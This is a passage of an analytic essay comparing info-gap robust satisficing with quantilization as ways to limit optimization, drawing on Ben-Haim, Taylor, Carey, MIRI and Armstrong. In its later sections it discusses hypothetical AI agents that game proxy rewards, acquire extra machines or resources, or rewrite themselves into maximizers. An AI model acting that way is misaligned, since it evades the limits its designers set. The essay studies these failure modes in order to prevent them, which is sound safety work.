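Sprenger (2012) argues in *Environmental Risk Analysis* that robustness is an essential part of precaution. Under the version of the precautionary principle that governments adopted at the 1992 Rio summit, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Some philosophers have turned the principle into a decision rule: always choose the act less likely to end in disaster. Martin Peterson showed in 2006 that such a rule conflicts with basic principles of rational choice. For example, under this rule a large increase in the chance of a good outcome can't outweigh a tiny increase in the chance of a fatal one. Sprenger therefore treats precaution as a demand on how scientists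 build, evaluate and use their models.

Sprenger argues that when scientists have several models, a policy that tolerates a hazard is precautionary only if structurally different models agree that the hazard may be negligible. In 1991 the economist William Nordhaus used a single model to argue that the best strategy was to cut greenhouse gas emissions very little unless climate damage was high. Sprenger objects that even the best available model would be too narrow a basis for that conclusion. Climate scientists have found that averages across different models fit observations better than single models do, because the models' individual biases tend to cancel out.

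This is a good reason to consult several models, provided they don't all share the same mistake, but not to measure a radius around one model's estimate. In a 2011 draft that Sniedovich quotes in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, Sprenger himself asked what justifies basing a robustness analysis on a single estimate that may be highly biased. He did see a practical advantage in being able to start from the best scientific model without averaging several.

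When there is only one model, Sprenger looks for robustness within it. His example is the Sumatran rhino. In 1987 conservation biologists used expected utility to rank several options for protecting the species, based on experts' estimates of the probability of each hazard. Captive breeding came first and policymakers adopted it, with disastrous results. Sprenger points out that captive breeding is especially vulnerable to accidents in the captive population, so underestimating their probability can greatly distort its expected utility. A later team reanalysed the problem with info-gap theory.

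The case shows why analysts should check whether a plan depends on an unreliable estimate, though one bad outcome doesn't show that the original decision was unreasonable. Analysts could run this check by recalculating expected utility with different probabilities, so the example supports testing for robustness more strongly than it supports choosing the most robust option.

### Does greater robustness mean a better chance of success?

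A larger radius would be worth having if it made success more likely. In *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, Ben-Haim proves three theorems that give conditions under which it does. He calls them "proxy theorems" because robustness serves as a proxy for the probability of meeting the target. Under these conditions, a decision-maker can choose the action most likely to succeed without knowing its probability of success.

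One of his examples is an animal looking for food. With his numbers scaled up, the animal has 10 hours until nightfall and needs 900 calories to survive the night. Its current site reliably yields 100 calories an hour. Another site should yield 110, but that estimate is very uncertain. The animal's predicted total is 1,090 calories if it leaves after 1 hour and 1,060 if it leaves after 4 hours.

An animal that leaves after 1 hour needs the new site to yield at least 89 calories an hour, whereas one that leaves after 4 hours needs only 83. Leaving later is therefore more robust, because it tolerates an error of 27 calories an hour instead of 21. It is also at least as likely to succeed under any probability distribution over the yields, since any yield of at least 89 is also at least 83. It is strictly more likely to succeed if the yield has some chance of falling between 83 and 89.

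A different target can reverse the advice. An animal that needs 900 calories is safest staying put for all 10 hours, which guarantees 1,000. If it needs 1,050, it will certainly die if it stays. Leaving after 1 hour then requires a yield of about 106 calories an hour, and leaving after 4 hours requires about 108, so leaving earlier is more robust and more likely to succeed.

The theorem behind this example has three main conditions:

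- The result depends on a single unknown number, and a rise in that number moves the result in the same direction for every action.
- The error sets grow continuously, and each action has a positive, finite robustness.
- Neither the error sets nor the true probabilities depend on which action the decision-maker chooses.

Under these conditions, the more robust action succeeds in every case where the less robust one does, and in some others. Ben-Haim gives the example of catching a plane. A traveler who allows more time will make the flight whenever one who allows less time would. The conclusion is reliable because it depends very little on info-gap theory. Someone who cared only about meeting the target could reach the same conclusion by comparing the cases in which each action succeeds, without choosing a best estimate or an error measure.

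The earlier farming example doesn't satisfy the first condition, because each crop can fail through too little rain or too much. The first crop needs 300 to 500 millimetres and the second needs 380 to 700, so the first was more robust with a forecast of 400. But if rainfall is equally likely to be anywhere from 200 to 800 millimetres, the first crop has a 33 percent chance of success and the second has a 53 percent chance. The more robust crop is less likely to succeed, which is possible because each crop succeeds in some conditions where the other fails. Sniedovich's objection to local analysis depends on similar cases, so the theorem doesn't answer it.

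### Actions with different errors

The running example doesn't meet the third condition, because its error sets depend on the action. A's estimate has an error weight of 20, and B's has a weight of 5. Another of Ben-Haim's theorems covers this case if dividing each action's error by its weight gives the same probability distribution for both actions, whatever that distribution is. At a target of 50, A then fails only if its error divided by its weight is below −2.5, and B fails only if its own is below −6. B is therefore more robust and at least as likely to succeed.

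If the outcomes follow bell curves centered on the estimates, with the weights as standard deviations, A has a 99.4 percent chance of reaching 50 and B is almost certain to. But suppose the analyst has misjudged B, and its true standard deviation is 15. B's calculated robustness is still 6, because the analyst still uses a weight of 5, but its chance of reaching 50 is only 97.7 percent. A is then more likely to succeed, although the analysis still favors B. This happens whenever B's true standard deviation exceeds 12, which is three fifths of A's.

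Ben-Haim himself gives an example of misleading error sets, which can be restated in terms of deliveries. Suppose a parcel must arrive within 2 days. One courier takes 1 day on average and the other half a day, and for both the probability of longer times falls off exponentially. An analyst who doesn't know this thinks the faster courier is less predictable, and so allows its delivery times to spread twice as widely at each horizon of uncertainty. The slower courier then has twice the robustness, but it has an 86 percent chance of delivering on time, compared with 98 percent for the faster one.

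The most general theorem replaces the requirement that errors be independent of the action with "coherence" between the error sets and the true probabilities, which Ben-Haim describes as a weak overlap of information. His formal definition has two parts: one action has a higher probability of meeting the target, and the error sets satisfy an inequality. Given the theorem's other conditions, that inequality holds exactly when the same action is more robust. Coherence therefore amounts to agreement between the rankings by probability and by robustness, which is what the decision-maker wanted to establish.

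The theorem still has some use, because an analyst can sometimes prove coherence for a whole family of distributions, as Ben-Haim does for investments with normally distributed returns. But the analyst then has to know that the true distribution belongs to that family, which the theorem can't establish.

### How could a user know that the conditions hold?

Some conditions follow from the structure of a problem, so they can be known without any probabilities. For example, an engineer knows that a heavier uniform load never helps a beam, and a farmer knows that planting a different crop won't change the rainfall. It is much harder to know that the errors of different actions have the same distribution after scaling, because that depends on how often errors of each size occur.

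Ben-Haim answers that agents can come to satisfy the conditions without knowing it. Animals and firms whose error models match the true probabilities survive more often, so both competition and trial and error favor such models. This might explain why foraging animals seem to settle for enough food instead of seeking the most. As advice, his answer works only for decisions that an agent faces many times in a stable environment. An agent planning something new has no such history and often can't safely learn by failing.

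A long history might also supply the missing probabilities, but the theorems are still useful when it supplies only the relative sizes of the errors, such as the ratio of 4 to 1 between A and B. If the errors otherwise have the same distribution, the agent can conclude that B is more likely to meet a target of 50. It can't conclude anything similar about the odd plan described earlier, because its record with ordinary plans doesn't reveal a hidden harm.

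Ben-Haim (2012) claims only that robust decisions are "sometimes" good probabilistic bets. When they are, the justification for robust satisficing differs from the one in the 2011 proposal to replace utility maximization. An agent that maximizes its chance of meeting a target is maximizing expected utility, with a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Robustness is then a way to find the action with the highest expected utility when the probabilities are unknown. The agent also needs a reason to care only about whether it meets the target, not about how far it exceeds or misses it.

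### Why count where a plan is good enough?

Someone who wants a robust plan doesn't have to satisfice. In 1966 Martin Starr proposed the "domain criterion", which considers every possible assignment of probabilities, gives them equal weight, and selects the plan that is best on the largest number of them. Starr argued that this was less sensitive to particular numbers than treating all states as equally likely. Lempert cites the criterion as an inspiration for Robust Decision Making, but the criterion counts how often a plan is best, not how often it is good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad call this robust optimizing and look to voting theory for a reason to prefer satisficing.

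Starr's criterion resembles plurality voting, in which each committee member votes for one favorite. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which members vote for every option they find acceptable. Suppose 60 percent of the committee prefers a combination of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40 percent prefers a tax alone. The combination wins under plurality voting. But if the ballot lists two versions of the combination, one with a generous subsidy and one with a modest subsidy, and its supporters split evenly between them, the tax wins with 40 percent, although most of the committee still prefers either version to the tax alone.

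| Voting method | Tax alone | Generous combination | Modest combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, before the split | 40% | 60% (undivided) | – |
| Plurality, after the split | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Approval, after the split | 40% | 60% | 60% |

The last row assumes that supporters of either combination approve of both, and that nobody approves of both a combination and the tax. Vote-splitting is arguably a greater problem in decision theory than in elections, because the way an analyst divides up the options is largely arbitrary. An analyst can turn one policy into a hundred by listing each way of implementing it separately. An AI agent that generates many variations on the same plan would face this problem constantly.

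Approval voting avoids the problem only if the standard of acceptability doesn't depend on which options are available. Robust Decision Making usually judges a policy by its regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best policy in the same future. Suppose that the undivided combination has low enough regret in 60 percent of futures and the tax does in the other 40 percent. Then a new policy becomes available that does far better than the combination in half of the combination's futures and fails in every other future. The combination and the new policy are now each acceptable in only 30 percent of futures, so the tax wins with 40 percent, although its results haven't changed. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed threshold.

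Lempert and colleagues defend regret by arguing that decision-makers don't want to look foolish later for having ignored a better option. Mogensen and Thorstad give this less weight, and add that a fixed threshold fits the idea of a catastrophe better than regret does. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nothing could have prevented it, although no available policy would then have had any regret.

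Info-gap theory satisfies this requirement when the target is fixed, because an action's robustness doesn't depend on the alternatives. It violates the requirement if the agent sets its target as a fraction of the best proxy value. With a fraction of 70 percent, the target for A and B is 70, and the agent chooses B, which has a robustness of 2, over A, which has 1.5. Adding an action with a proxy value of 110 and an error weight of 100 raises the target to 77. The agent then chooses A, which has a robustness of 1.15, compared with 0.6 for B and 0.33 for the new action. Operations researchers who set their targets relative to the estimated optimum may have the same problem.

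Info-gap theory also provides its own reason to satisfice, because a robustness radius can favor B only if the agent accepts results below the best one predicted. If an analyst instead measured how large an error an action tolerates before it is no longer the best, rather than before it misses a target, the agent would choose A, as a maximizer would. At a horizon of zero, only the action with the highest proxy value is the best, so every other action would have no robustness.

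The voting argument is less decisive. Vote-splitting alone doesn't show that a robust decision-maker ought to satisfice. Mogensen and Thorstad regard other voting methods as the strongest obstacle to the argument, since approval voting may beat plurality voting without being the best method. If the options are compared in pairs, for example, each version of the combination beats the tax by 60 to 40, with no need for a threshold. But pairwise voting has its own problem, because majorities can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

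### Does satisficing permit dominated options?

An option is dominated if another is at least as good in every possible case and better in some. Slote's form of satisficing permits a dominated option if it is good enough, and robust satisficing might seem to do the same. Suppose one policy is worth 60 in every future and another is worth 70. If the threshold is 50, both are acceptable in every future, so a rule that only counts acceptable results can't rank one above the other.

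The same can happen in info-gap theory. At a target of 50, B has a robustness of 6. A version of B that throws away everything it earns above 50 also has a robustness of 6, because it misses the target in the same cases. The rule ranks the two equally, although the wasteful version is never better and is usually worse.

Mogensen and Thorstad reply that robust satisficing can be necessary for rational choice without being sufficient. A decision-maker may first identify the most robustly satisfactory options and then choose among them on other grounds, for example by ruling out any that are dominated. The agent would then reject the wasteful version of B.

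This works well in info-gap theory, because a dominated action can tie with a better one but can't be more robust, provided that the analyst tests both against the same possibilities. Separate error weights can break that guarantee. Suppose that an action always delivers 10 points more than B. Its proxy value is 90, and its errors are the same as B's. If the analyst overlooks the shared errors and gives the action a weight of 20 because it looks unfamiliar, its robustness at a target of 50 is 2, compared with 6 for B. An analyst who checked only the most robust options for dominance would then choose B, even though it is dominated, so the check has to cover all the options.

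The reply also makes robust satisficing less modest, because an agent that rejects dominated options will take more than its target whenever it can get more without doing worse in any possible case.

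## Is robust satisficing better founded than quantilization?

A robust satisficer that gives each action its own error weight avoids an odd plan only if it already has a reason to distrust that plan. Jessica Taylor designed the quantilizer for an agent that can't tell which of its plans would do harm, so it protects itself by staying close to the base distribution γ. A robust satisficer that measures error relative to γ becomes a quantilizer.

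### Taylor's theorem

Suppose the agent acts at random according to a policy *p*, which gives each action *a* a probability *p*(*a*). The true value of an action is again V(*a*) − c(*a*), with c(*a*) never negative. Taylor's 2016 paper proves two things about a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction *q* of γ:

- Its expected cost is at most 1/*q* times the expected cost of γ, whatever the costs are.
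- No other policy that keeps to this limit for every possible cost function has a higher expected proxy value.

MIRI explains that the cost of relying on the quantilizer is at most 10 times the cost of relying on γ when *q* is 0.1, and at most 100 times when *q* is 0.01.

The first part holds because a quantilizer takes any action at most 1/*q* times as often as γ does. If γ takes a harmful action once in 1,000 decisions, a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.1 takes it at most once in 100. For the second part, a policy that exceeds this cap for some action would break the limit if all the harm came from that action. Every policy that satisfies the guarantee must therefore respect the cap for every action. Such a policy gets the highest proxy value by giving the best-ranked actions their maximum probability, in order, until the probabilities add up to 1.

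The guarantee is only relative to γ, so it means little if γ itself does a lot of harm. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, makes it absolute by assuming that the average harm the proxy misses under γ is at most some number *k*. The quantilizer's expected true value is then at least its expected proxy value minus *k*/*q*. Carey also shows that, for any given *k*, among policies that take only actions γ might take, the one with the best guaranteed true value is a quantilizer. This result uses maximin with a fixed horizon of uncertainty, the kind of rule that Ben-Haim contrasts with his own.

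### The same costs in an info-gap model

An agent using info-gap theory fixes the target and looks for the largest horizon of uncertainty. The result below is an original calculation, not a published theorem, but the proof takes only a few lines.

E_p and E_γ denote averages under *p* and γ. A policy's result is its expected true value, E_p[V] − E_p[c], and the target *r* is the lowest expected true value the designers accept. The best estimate is that there are no hidden costs. At horizon α, the set U(α) contains every cost function c ≥ 0 with E_γ[c] ≤ α. These sets satisfy both of Ben-Haim's axioms if the agent considers only actions that have positive probability under γ.

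The worst cost function in U(α) puts the whole cost on the action that *p* overuses most in comparison with γ. Let *m* be the largest value of *p*(*a*)/γ(*a*). The expected cost under *p* is then α·*m*, and the robustness of the policy is

α̂(*p*, *r*) = (E_p[V] − *r*)/*m*

or zero if the policy's expected proxy value is below the target. To find the best policy, note that *p*(*a*) ≤ *m*·γ(*a*) for every action. Therefore

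E_p[V] − *r* ≤ E_p[max(V − *r*, 0)] ≤ *m* · E_γ[max(V − *r*, 0)].

Dividing by *m* shows that no policy can have a robustness above E_γ[max(V − *r*, 0)]. An agent reaches that limit by sampling from γ restricted to the actions with a proxy value of at least *r*. This policy never takes an action below the target, so the first inequality becomes an equality. It takes every other action 1/*q* times as often as γ does, where *q* is the probability that γ picks an action that meets the target, so the second inequality also becomes an equality. This policy is a quantilizer. The agent can include or leave out actions with a proxy value of exactly *r* without changing its robustness.

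Suppose γ is equally likely to take any of 100 actions, with proxy values from 1 to 100.

| Policy | Average proxy value | *m* | Robustness at *r* = 90 | Robustness at *r* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action only | 100 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Top 5 | 98 | 20 | 0.40 | 2.40 |
| Top 11 | 95 | 9.1 | 0.55 | 4.95 |
| Top 25 | 88 | 4 | 0 | 9.50 |
| Top 51 | 75 | 1.96 | 0 | 12.75 |
| All 100 | 50.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

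With a target of 90, the most robust policy samples from the 11 actions worth 90 or more and has a robustness of 0.55, compared with 0.10 for the maximizer. With a target of 50, it samples from the top 51 actions and has a robustness of 12.75, compared with 0.50 for the maximizer. At that target, copying γ is no more robust than maximizing, because γ's average is barely above 50.

A robustness of 0.55 corresponds to a hidden loss of 55 points on one action in a hundred. If that action is among the top 11, an agent that samples from them takes it once in 11 decisions and loses 5 points on average, which lowers its average score from 95 to exactly the target of 90. The maximizer misses that target if its one action has a hidden loss of more than 10 points.

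Suppose the action with a proxy value of 100 is the odd plan, which hides a harm of 90. The maximizer gets 10. The robust policy for a target of 50 gets about 73 on average, because it takes the odd plan only once in 51 decisions. The robust policy for a target of 90 gets about 87 and misses its target, because the average hidden harm under γ is 0.9 and the policy can withstand only 0.55. Neither robust policy requires the agent to know which plan is odd, whereas the error weights used earlier did.

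### Why the agent has to randomize

If an agent must choose a single action *a*, the robustness of that choice is (V(*a*) − *r*) · γ(*a*). This is the formula from the earlier example of A and B, with an error weight of 1/γ(*a*). The weights of 20 and 5 would be correct if γ gave A a probability of 5 percent and B a probability of 20 percent. Measuring error by γ therefore fixes the ratio between the weights, which info-gap theory leaves to the analyst, and it treats an action as less reliable the less probable it is under γ.

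At a target of 50, A alone has a robustness of 2.5 and B alone has 6. If no other action in γ reaches 50, the most robust policy takes A one time in five and B otherwise, and its robustness is 8.5, the sum of the two. Mixing helps because a hidden cost on one action hurts the agent only when it takes that action.

If all actions are equally likely under γ, the one with the highest proxy value is the most robust, so an agent that picks a single action is a maximizer again. As γ spreads its probability more finely over possible actions, the robustness of any single action approaches zero. On guarantees, Carey similarly argues that when the actions form a continuum, a fixed choice can be arbitrarily bad, even if the agent picks it by weighing proxy value against similarity to human demonstrations.

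More careful reasoning about the proxy doesn't always remove the problem. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. One of these agents treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. The paper constructs cases with at most two corrupted states in which this agent still settles on one of them and stays there. With 100 risky states, it does 0.99 worse per step than the best policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that instead chose at random among the 11 best-looking states would land on a corrupted one with probability at most 2/11.

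Randomizing protects the agent only if the target applies to the average result and the costs don't depend on which action is drawn. If every action the agent might draw had to be sure to reach *r*, the policy would be only as robust as its least robust action, and the agent would do best to take the top action every time. And someone who could see which action the agent had drawn, and then raise its cost, could do as much harm to a randomizing agent as to a deterministic one.

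If the agent can sample from γ, it can easily carry out the most robust policy by drawing actions one at a time and taking the first whose proxy value meets the target. This is Simon's original satisficing rule, with γ setting the order of the search. It takes about nine draws on average at a target of 90 and two at a target of 50. But if the agent finds candidates with its own optimizer instead of sampling them from γ, it may reach plans that γ would almost never produce, and the same acceptance rule then gives no protection.

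### A penalty instead of a cutoff

In reinforcement learning, developers commonly keep a policy close to γ with a penalty, which is a weight *k* times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between *p* and γ. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, interpret such penalties as protection against an imagined adversary who changes the reward. Their formulas imply that a penalty with weight *k* guards against every error c for which E_γ[exp(c/*k*)] ≤ 1. These sets grow with *k*, so *k* can serve as the horizon of uncertainty. (They also contain favorable errors at every horizon, which stretches the contraction axiom but doesn't affect the worst case.) The best result that any policy can guarantee at horizon *k* is *k* · log E_γ[exp(V/*k*)], which falls from the highest proxy value towards γ's average as *k* rises. For a target *r* between those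 two values, the most robust policy therefore uses the largest *k* for which

*k* · log E_γ[exp(V/*k*)] = *r*

and takes each action with a probability proportional to γ(*a*) · exp(V(*a*)/*k*). The target thus fixes the penalty weight, which developers would otherwise have to choose directly.

With 100 equally likely actions and a target of 90, *k* is about 3. The agent takes the action with the highest proxy value 28 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the quantilizer. It can do this because the errors in this model may be positive or negative but can't make γ worse on average than its proxy values predict. Hidden costs that are never negative do make γ worse, and the penalized policy's robustness to them is only 0.26, about half the quantilizer's. At a target of 50, which γ already meets on average, the agent copies γ.

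### Choosing a fraction or a target

Both rules need γ. In addition, Taylor's rule needs a fraction *q*, and robust satisficing needs a target *r*. When the task has a natural standard, *r* is easier to state than *q*. A designer who sets *q* has to decide what multiple of γ's harm is tolerable, and may be unable to judge that without knowing how much harm γ does.

A robust satisficer with a fixed target also becomes less selective as the task gets easier, whereas a quantilizer with a fixed *q* does not. Suppose better technology doubles all 100 proxy values. A quantilizer with a *q* of 0.11 still samples from the top 11 actions, which now average 190, and may still do up to 9.1 times as much harm as γ. A robust satisficer with a target of 90 now accepts 56 actions, so its limit drops to 1.8 times.

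A robust satisficer becomes more selective on harder tasks, and the rule sets no limit on this. A target of 99.5 leaves a single action and turns the agent into a maximizer. An inflated proxy value can make such a narrow choice look safe. If the odd plan had a proxy value of 1,000 and the target were 150, the agent would take the odd plan every time and calculate a robustness of 8.5, because the calculation treats the inflated value as the best estimate. A quantilizer with a *q* of 0.11 would still take it only once in 11 decisions. The designers could get the same protection from a robust satisficer by adding a minimum *q* and having the agent report failure when too few of γ's actions meet the target, but they would then be choosing both the target and the minimum *q*.

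If designers can put an upper limit on the average hidden cost under γ, they don't need a target. Suppose they know that this average is at most 2. Sampling from the top 20 actions then gives the best guarantee, an average of at least 80.5. A robust satisficer with a target of 50 would sample from the top 51 and guarantee only about 71, giving up more than 9 points to guard against costs that can't occur. A target is useful when nobody can state such a limit, which is the situation Ben-Haim has in mind.

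Info-gap theory therefore adds to quantilization a reason to choose one *q* over another. The reason to stay close to γ at all comes from the error model, and an agent without a trustworthy γ would lack that reason under either rule.

### Other kinds of hidden error

The derivation assumes that hidden errors only make actions worse and that they are modest on average under γ. Carey also considers cases where such assumptions fail. If hidden effects can be good without limit but no worse than some fixed loss, either maximizing or copying γ gives the best guarantee. If they can be good or bad without limit, only copying γ gives any guarantee. The choice that robust satisficing recommends changes with the assumptions in a similar way.

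| Assumption about the error | Most robust policy |
|---|---|
| Every proxy value may be too high by the same amount α | The action with the highest proxy value |
| Hidden costs only, averaging at most α under γ | γ restricted to actions with V ≥ *r* |
| Errors of either sign and any size, averaging at most α under γ | γ itself, if its average meets *r* |

The first row is the earlier result about equal errors. In the last row, a huge benefit from an action that the agent takes less often than γ can offset a huge harm from one that it takes more often. The average under γ stays the same, but the agent's loss has no limit. So the same rule leads to maximizing, quantilizing or imitating, depending on what the designers believe about mistakes in the proxy.

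Taylor's assumption fits tasks that people demonstrate well while forgetting to mention some of the ways they can go wrong, because the proxy then errs mostly by omitting harms. It poorly describes a general-purpose agent whose ordinary actions have large unforeseen effects, which MIRI lists among the cases that quantilizers handle badly. Suppose each ordinary action has a hidden effect of +1,000 or −1,000, equally often. These effects cancel out under γ, and its expected cost, counting only the harms, is 500. But a quantilizer may not keep the offsetting benefits. If the top 11 actions all happened to be harmful, a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.11 would lose 1,000 on every decision. The robust policy is no better off, because even at a target of 50 it can withstand an average hidden cost of only 12.75, far less than 500.

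A designer who knew the probabilities of the errors would need neither robust satisficing nor quantilization. The *AISC team report*, by a group that studied "soft" optimization in 2023, concludes that an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about true value should maximize expected utility. In two of the group's examples, the proxy is much noisier for some actions than for others, and expected true value first rises with proxy value, then falls back towards the average for all actions. An agent that knew this would maximize expected true value by choosing an action with a moderate proxy value, without setting a target or randomizing.

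The group doubts that a real agent could have such beliefs. The agent's estimate of the error distribution would be another proxy, and an agent that maximized against it could run into Goodhart's law again. This problem is a reason to consider quantilizers and robust satisficers, but it also applies to them, because their designers may be wrong about γ or the error model. The designers have less to get right, though, because they need only a limit on an average, or a target in place of one, rather than the whole distribution of errors.

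### Objections to quantilizers that also apply here

#### The best-looking actions may all be harmful

A quantilizer is no help if every action with a high proxy value is harmful. Suppose the true value of each of the top 11 actions is 50 below its proxy value. A quantilizer with a *q* of 0.11 then gets 45 on average, and so does a robust satisficer with a target of 90. With a target of 50, the robust satisficer gets about 64, because most of the 51 actions it accepts are harmless. A larger *q* would also raise the quantilizer's average, but if *q* is too large, a quantilizer mostly takes mediocre actions. A robust satisficer partly avoids this problem because it never takes an action with a proxy value below the target. But the designers must set a target that is neither too low to be useful nor so high that only harmful actions meet it, and they may not know whether such a target exists.

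#### Variations on one plan

If γ describes how often people act in each way, listing a plan in many versions is harmless, because the versions share the original plan's probability. It is dangerous when γ treats every plan on a list as equally likely. Suppose an agent's plan generator lists 100 versions of the odd plan alongside the 99 other actions. Then 110 entries meet a target of 90, and 100 of them are the odd plan, so the agent's chance of taking it rises from 9 percent to 91 percent. The vote-splitting problem in Robust Decision Making had the same source, and the remedy is again a measure that doesn't depend on how someone divides up the options.

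#### Repeated choices

MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If each decision does its own separate harm, the total is still at most 1/*q* times the total under γ. But some harms depend on a combination of choices, as when a series of payments, each of an ordinary size, empties an account. The limit for such a harm is the product of the limits for each decision. Suppose a harm occurs exactly when all five decisions in a sequence have proxy values of 90 or more. Sampling from γ causes it about once in 62,000 sequences, but an agent that samples from the top 11 actions each time causes it in every sequence. With a target of 50 for each decision, a harm that depends on all five can become at most 29 times as likely as under γ, but this limit still grows with each further decision.

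The agent can reduce the problem by treating a whole sequence of decisions as one action. With two decisions and a target of 180 for their total, the most robust policy samples from the pairs that add up to 180 or more. This policy makes a harmful combination at most 43 times as likely as γ does, compared with 83 times for an agent that applies a target of 90 to each decision. The policy's average total is 187, slightly below the other agent's 190.

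This becomes impractical for long sequences. Over 100 independent decisions, actions drawn from γ almost never average near 90, so a robust satisficer that kept *r* at 90 would select extremely rare sequences and have almost no robustness. A quantilizer that applied a *q* of 0.11 to the whole sequence would keep its limit of 9.1 times but lose most of the benefit, because the average proxy value per decision would rise only from 50.5 to about 55.

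#### Handing the task to a maximizer

A satisficer might also meet its target by building a maximizer. MIRI argues that a quantilizer is unlikely to do this if building a maximizer has very low probability under γ. The robust policy derived here is the same as the quantilizer's, so it has the same protection. A robust satisficer that measures error without γ lacks this protection, and might even favor creating a powerful assistant or acquiring extra resources to widen its margin.

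#### Building one

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a reply to a reader on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, says that how to train one is an open problem. Designers usually have only a sample of human behavior and a model that imitates it imperfectly, rather than γ itself, and either can misrepresent how common a rare action is. Such an error changes *m*, and therefore every robustness calculated above.

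Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments where the proxy reward differs from the true one. In one, the proxy rewards a one-legged robot for leaning forward, while the true reward is for staying up and moving ahead. An agent trained to maximize the proxy leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations got more true reward than the maximizers in all three environments, although Taylor's guarantee applied to only one of them, a pinball game where hidden effects can only be harmful.

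The quantilizers compared less well with plain imitation of the demonstrations. A quantilizer with a *q* of 0.01 did much better than imitation in the robot environment, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the pinball game and in a task about driving a car up a hill. The theorem gives no guarantee for the robot environment, the only one where a quantilizer clearly improved on imitation.

These results are relevant to robust satisficing because each *q* corresponds to a target, and the agent has to learn from the demonstrations that meet that target. Carey had 380 recorded games of pinball, so a target that only 1 percent of them reached would leave the agent about four games to learn from.

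## Does maximizing robustness keep an agent's ambition bounded?

A robust satisficer that measures error without γ has no built-in reason to stay close to ordinary behavior. Its target limits what it has to achieve, but not how much it may do to make sure of it.

Suppose an agent needs 10 units of a product, and its best estimate is that each machine it builds will make 10. All the machines may fall short by the same fraction α, perhaps because they share a design. The output of *n* machines is then 10*n*(1 − α), which reaches 10 as long as α is at most 1 − 1/*n*. The robustness is therefore

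α̂ = 1 − 1/*n*.

Robustness is 0 for one machine, 0.5 for two, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. Every extra machine raises it, so an agent that maximizes robustness always prefers to build another. With a hundred machines, the agent predicts an output of 1,000 units, 990 of which serve only as a margin for error.

An ordinary maximizer with a limited goal can behave the same way. If the shortfall is equally likely to be any fraction from 0 to 1, the chance that *n* machines make enough is also 1 − 1/*n*. An agent whose utility is 1 if it has 10 units and 0 if it has fewer would therefore keep building too, although its utility can never exceed 1.

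The gains in robustness shrink quickly. The second machine adds 0.5 and the 101st adds about 0.0001, so almost any cost the agent counted would outweigh the benefit of the later machines. But a robustness calculation leaves out costs unless they affect whether the agent meets its target. A known limit on the error would also stop the agent. If the shortfall can't exceed 90 percent, ten machines are sure to make enough and an eleventh adds nothing.

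Fragility, the measure that Long and colleagues use, gives a different result. If the machines may fail completely, the agent could end up 10 units short however many it builds. The fragility is 10 for any number of machines, so the agent is indifferent between one and a hundred. If the machines' output can't fall more than 90 percent below the estimate, the fragility falls from 10 with one machine to 8.9 with two and 0 with ten. An agent that minimizes fragility therefore has no reason to build more than ten, but it builds ten times as many as its best estimate requires.

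### Satisficing as optimization

Sniedovich has long argued that the contrast between satisficing and optimizing is mostly a matter of style. In *The satisficing vs optimizing debate*, he shows that anyone can rewrite a satisficing problem as an optimization problem by giving a value of 1 to every option that meets the requirements and 0 to every other option. The options that maximize this function are exactly the ones that meet the requirements. In one of his examples, the task is to find a path of length between 125 and 176 through a network. Every such path scores 1, so all of them are optimal.

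He concludes that the important question is what to optimize and what to satisfice. Info-gap theory satisfices the result and maximizes robustness. Sniedovich points out that Ben-Haim presented the model as "robust optimizing" in the 2001 edition of his book and as "robust satisficing" in the 2006 edition.

The rewriting makes no practical difference when the agent knows what each option will do, because all the acceptable options score 1 and the agent has no reason to look for a better one. Under uncertainty, the agent may not know which options score 1, so it needs another quantity to rank them by. The obvious candidates are the probability of success and the largest tolerable error. An agent with enough resources can nearly always raise either of them a little further, which is how an agent that needs 10 units comes to want a hundred machines.

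Simon's satisficer doesn't have this problem. If it only requires an expected output of 10, it can build one machine and stop.

### Could a satisficer turn itself into a maximizer?

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a set level. If its utility is the number of paperclips and the level is 9, it can stop when it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten. Armstrong argues that such an agent may still be as dangerous as a maximizer if it can modify itself. For any utility function U,

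E[U, if an agent maximizes U] ≥ E[U, if an otherwise identical agent satisfices U].

The inequality holds because a maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, whereas a satisficer sometimes doesn't. So a satisficer with a complicated plan that would meet its target could also meet that target by turning itself into a maximizer and letting the maximizer carry out the plan. This may be the simpler option for an agent that can easily rewrite its own code.

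Readers objected that a satisficer already sure of meeting its target would gain nothing by becoming a maximizer. The inequality shows only that the change is acceptable to the agent, and other plans may be acceptable too. Whether the agent rewrites itself depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans, which Armstrong's definition does not specify. He returned to the issue in a 2015 post, "Satisficers' undefined behaviour", according to GreaterWrong's *Satisficer* page.

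One reader supplied a case in which a satisficer has to rewrite herself as a maximizer to meet her target. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips and enters a game that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. If she first rewrote herself as a maximizer, she would hold out for 10 and expect 9. This assumes that Sally makes each choice separately. If she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, she would plan to refuse the 9 and wouldn't need to rewrite herself.

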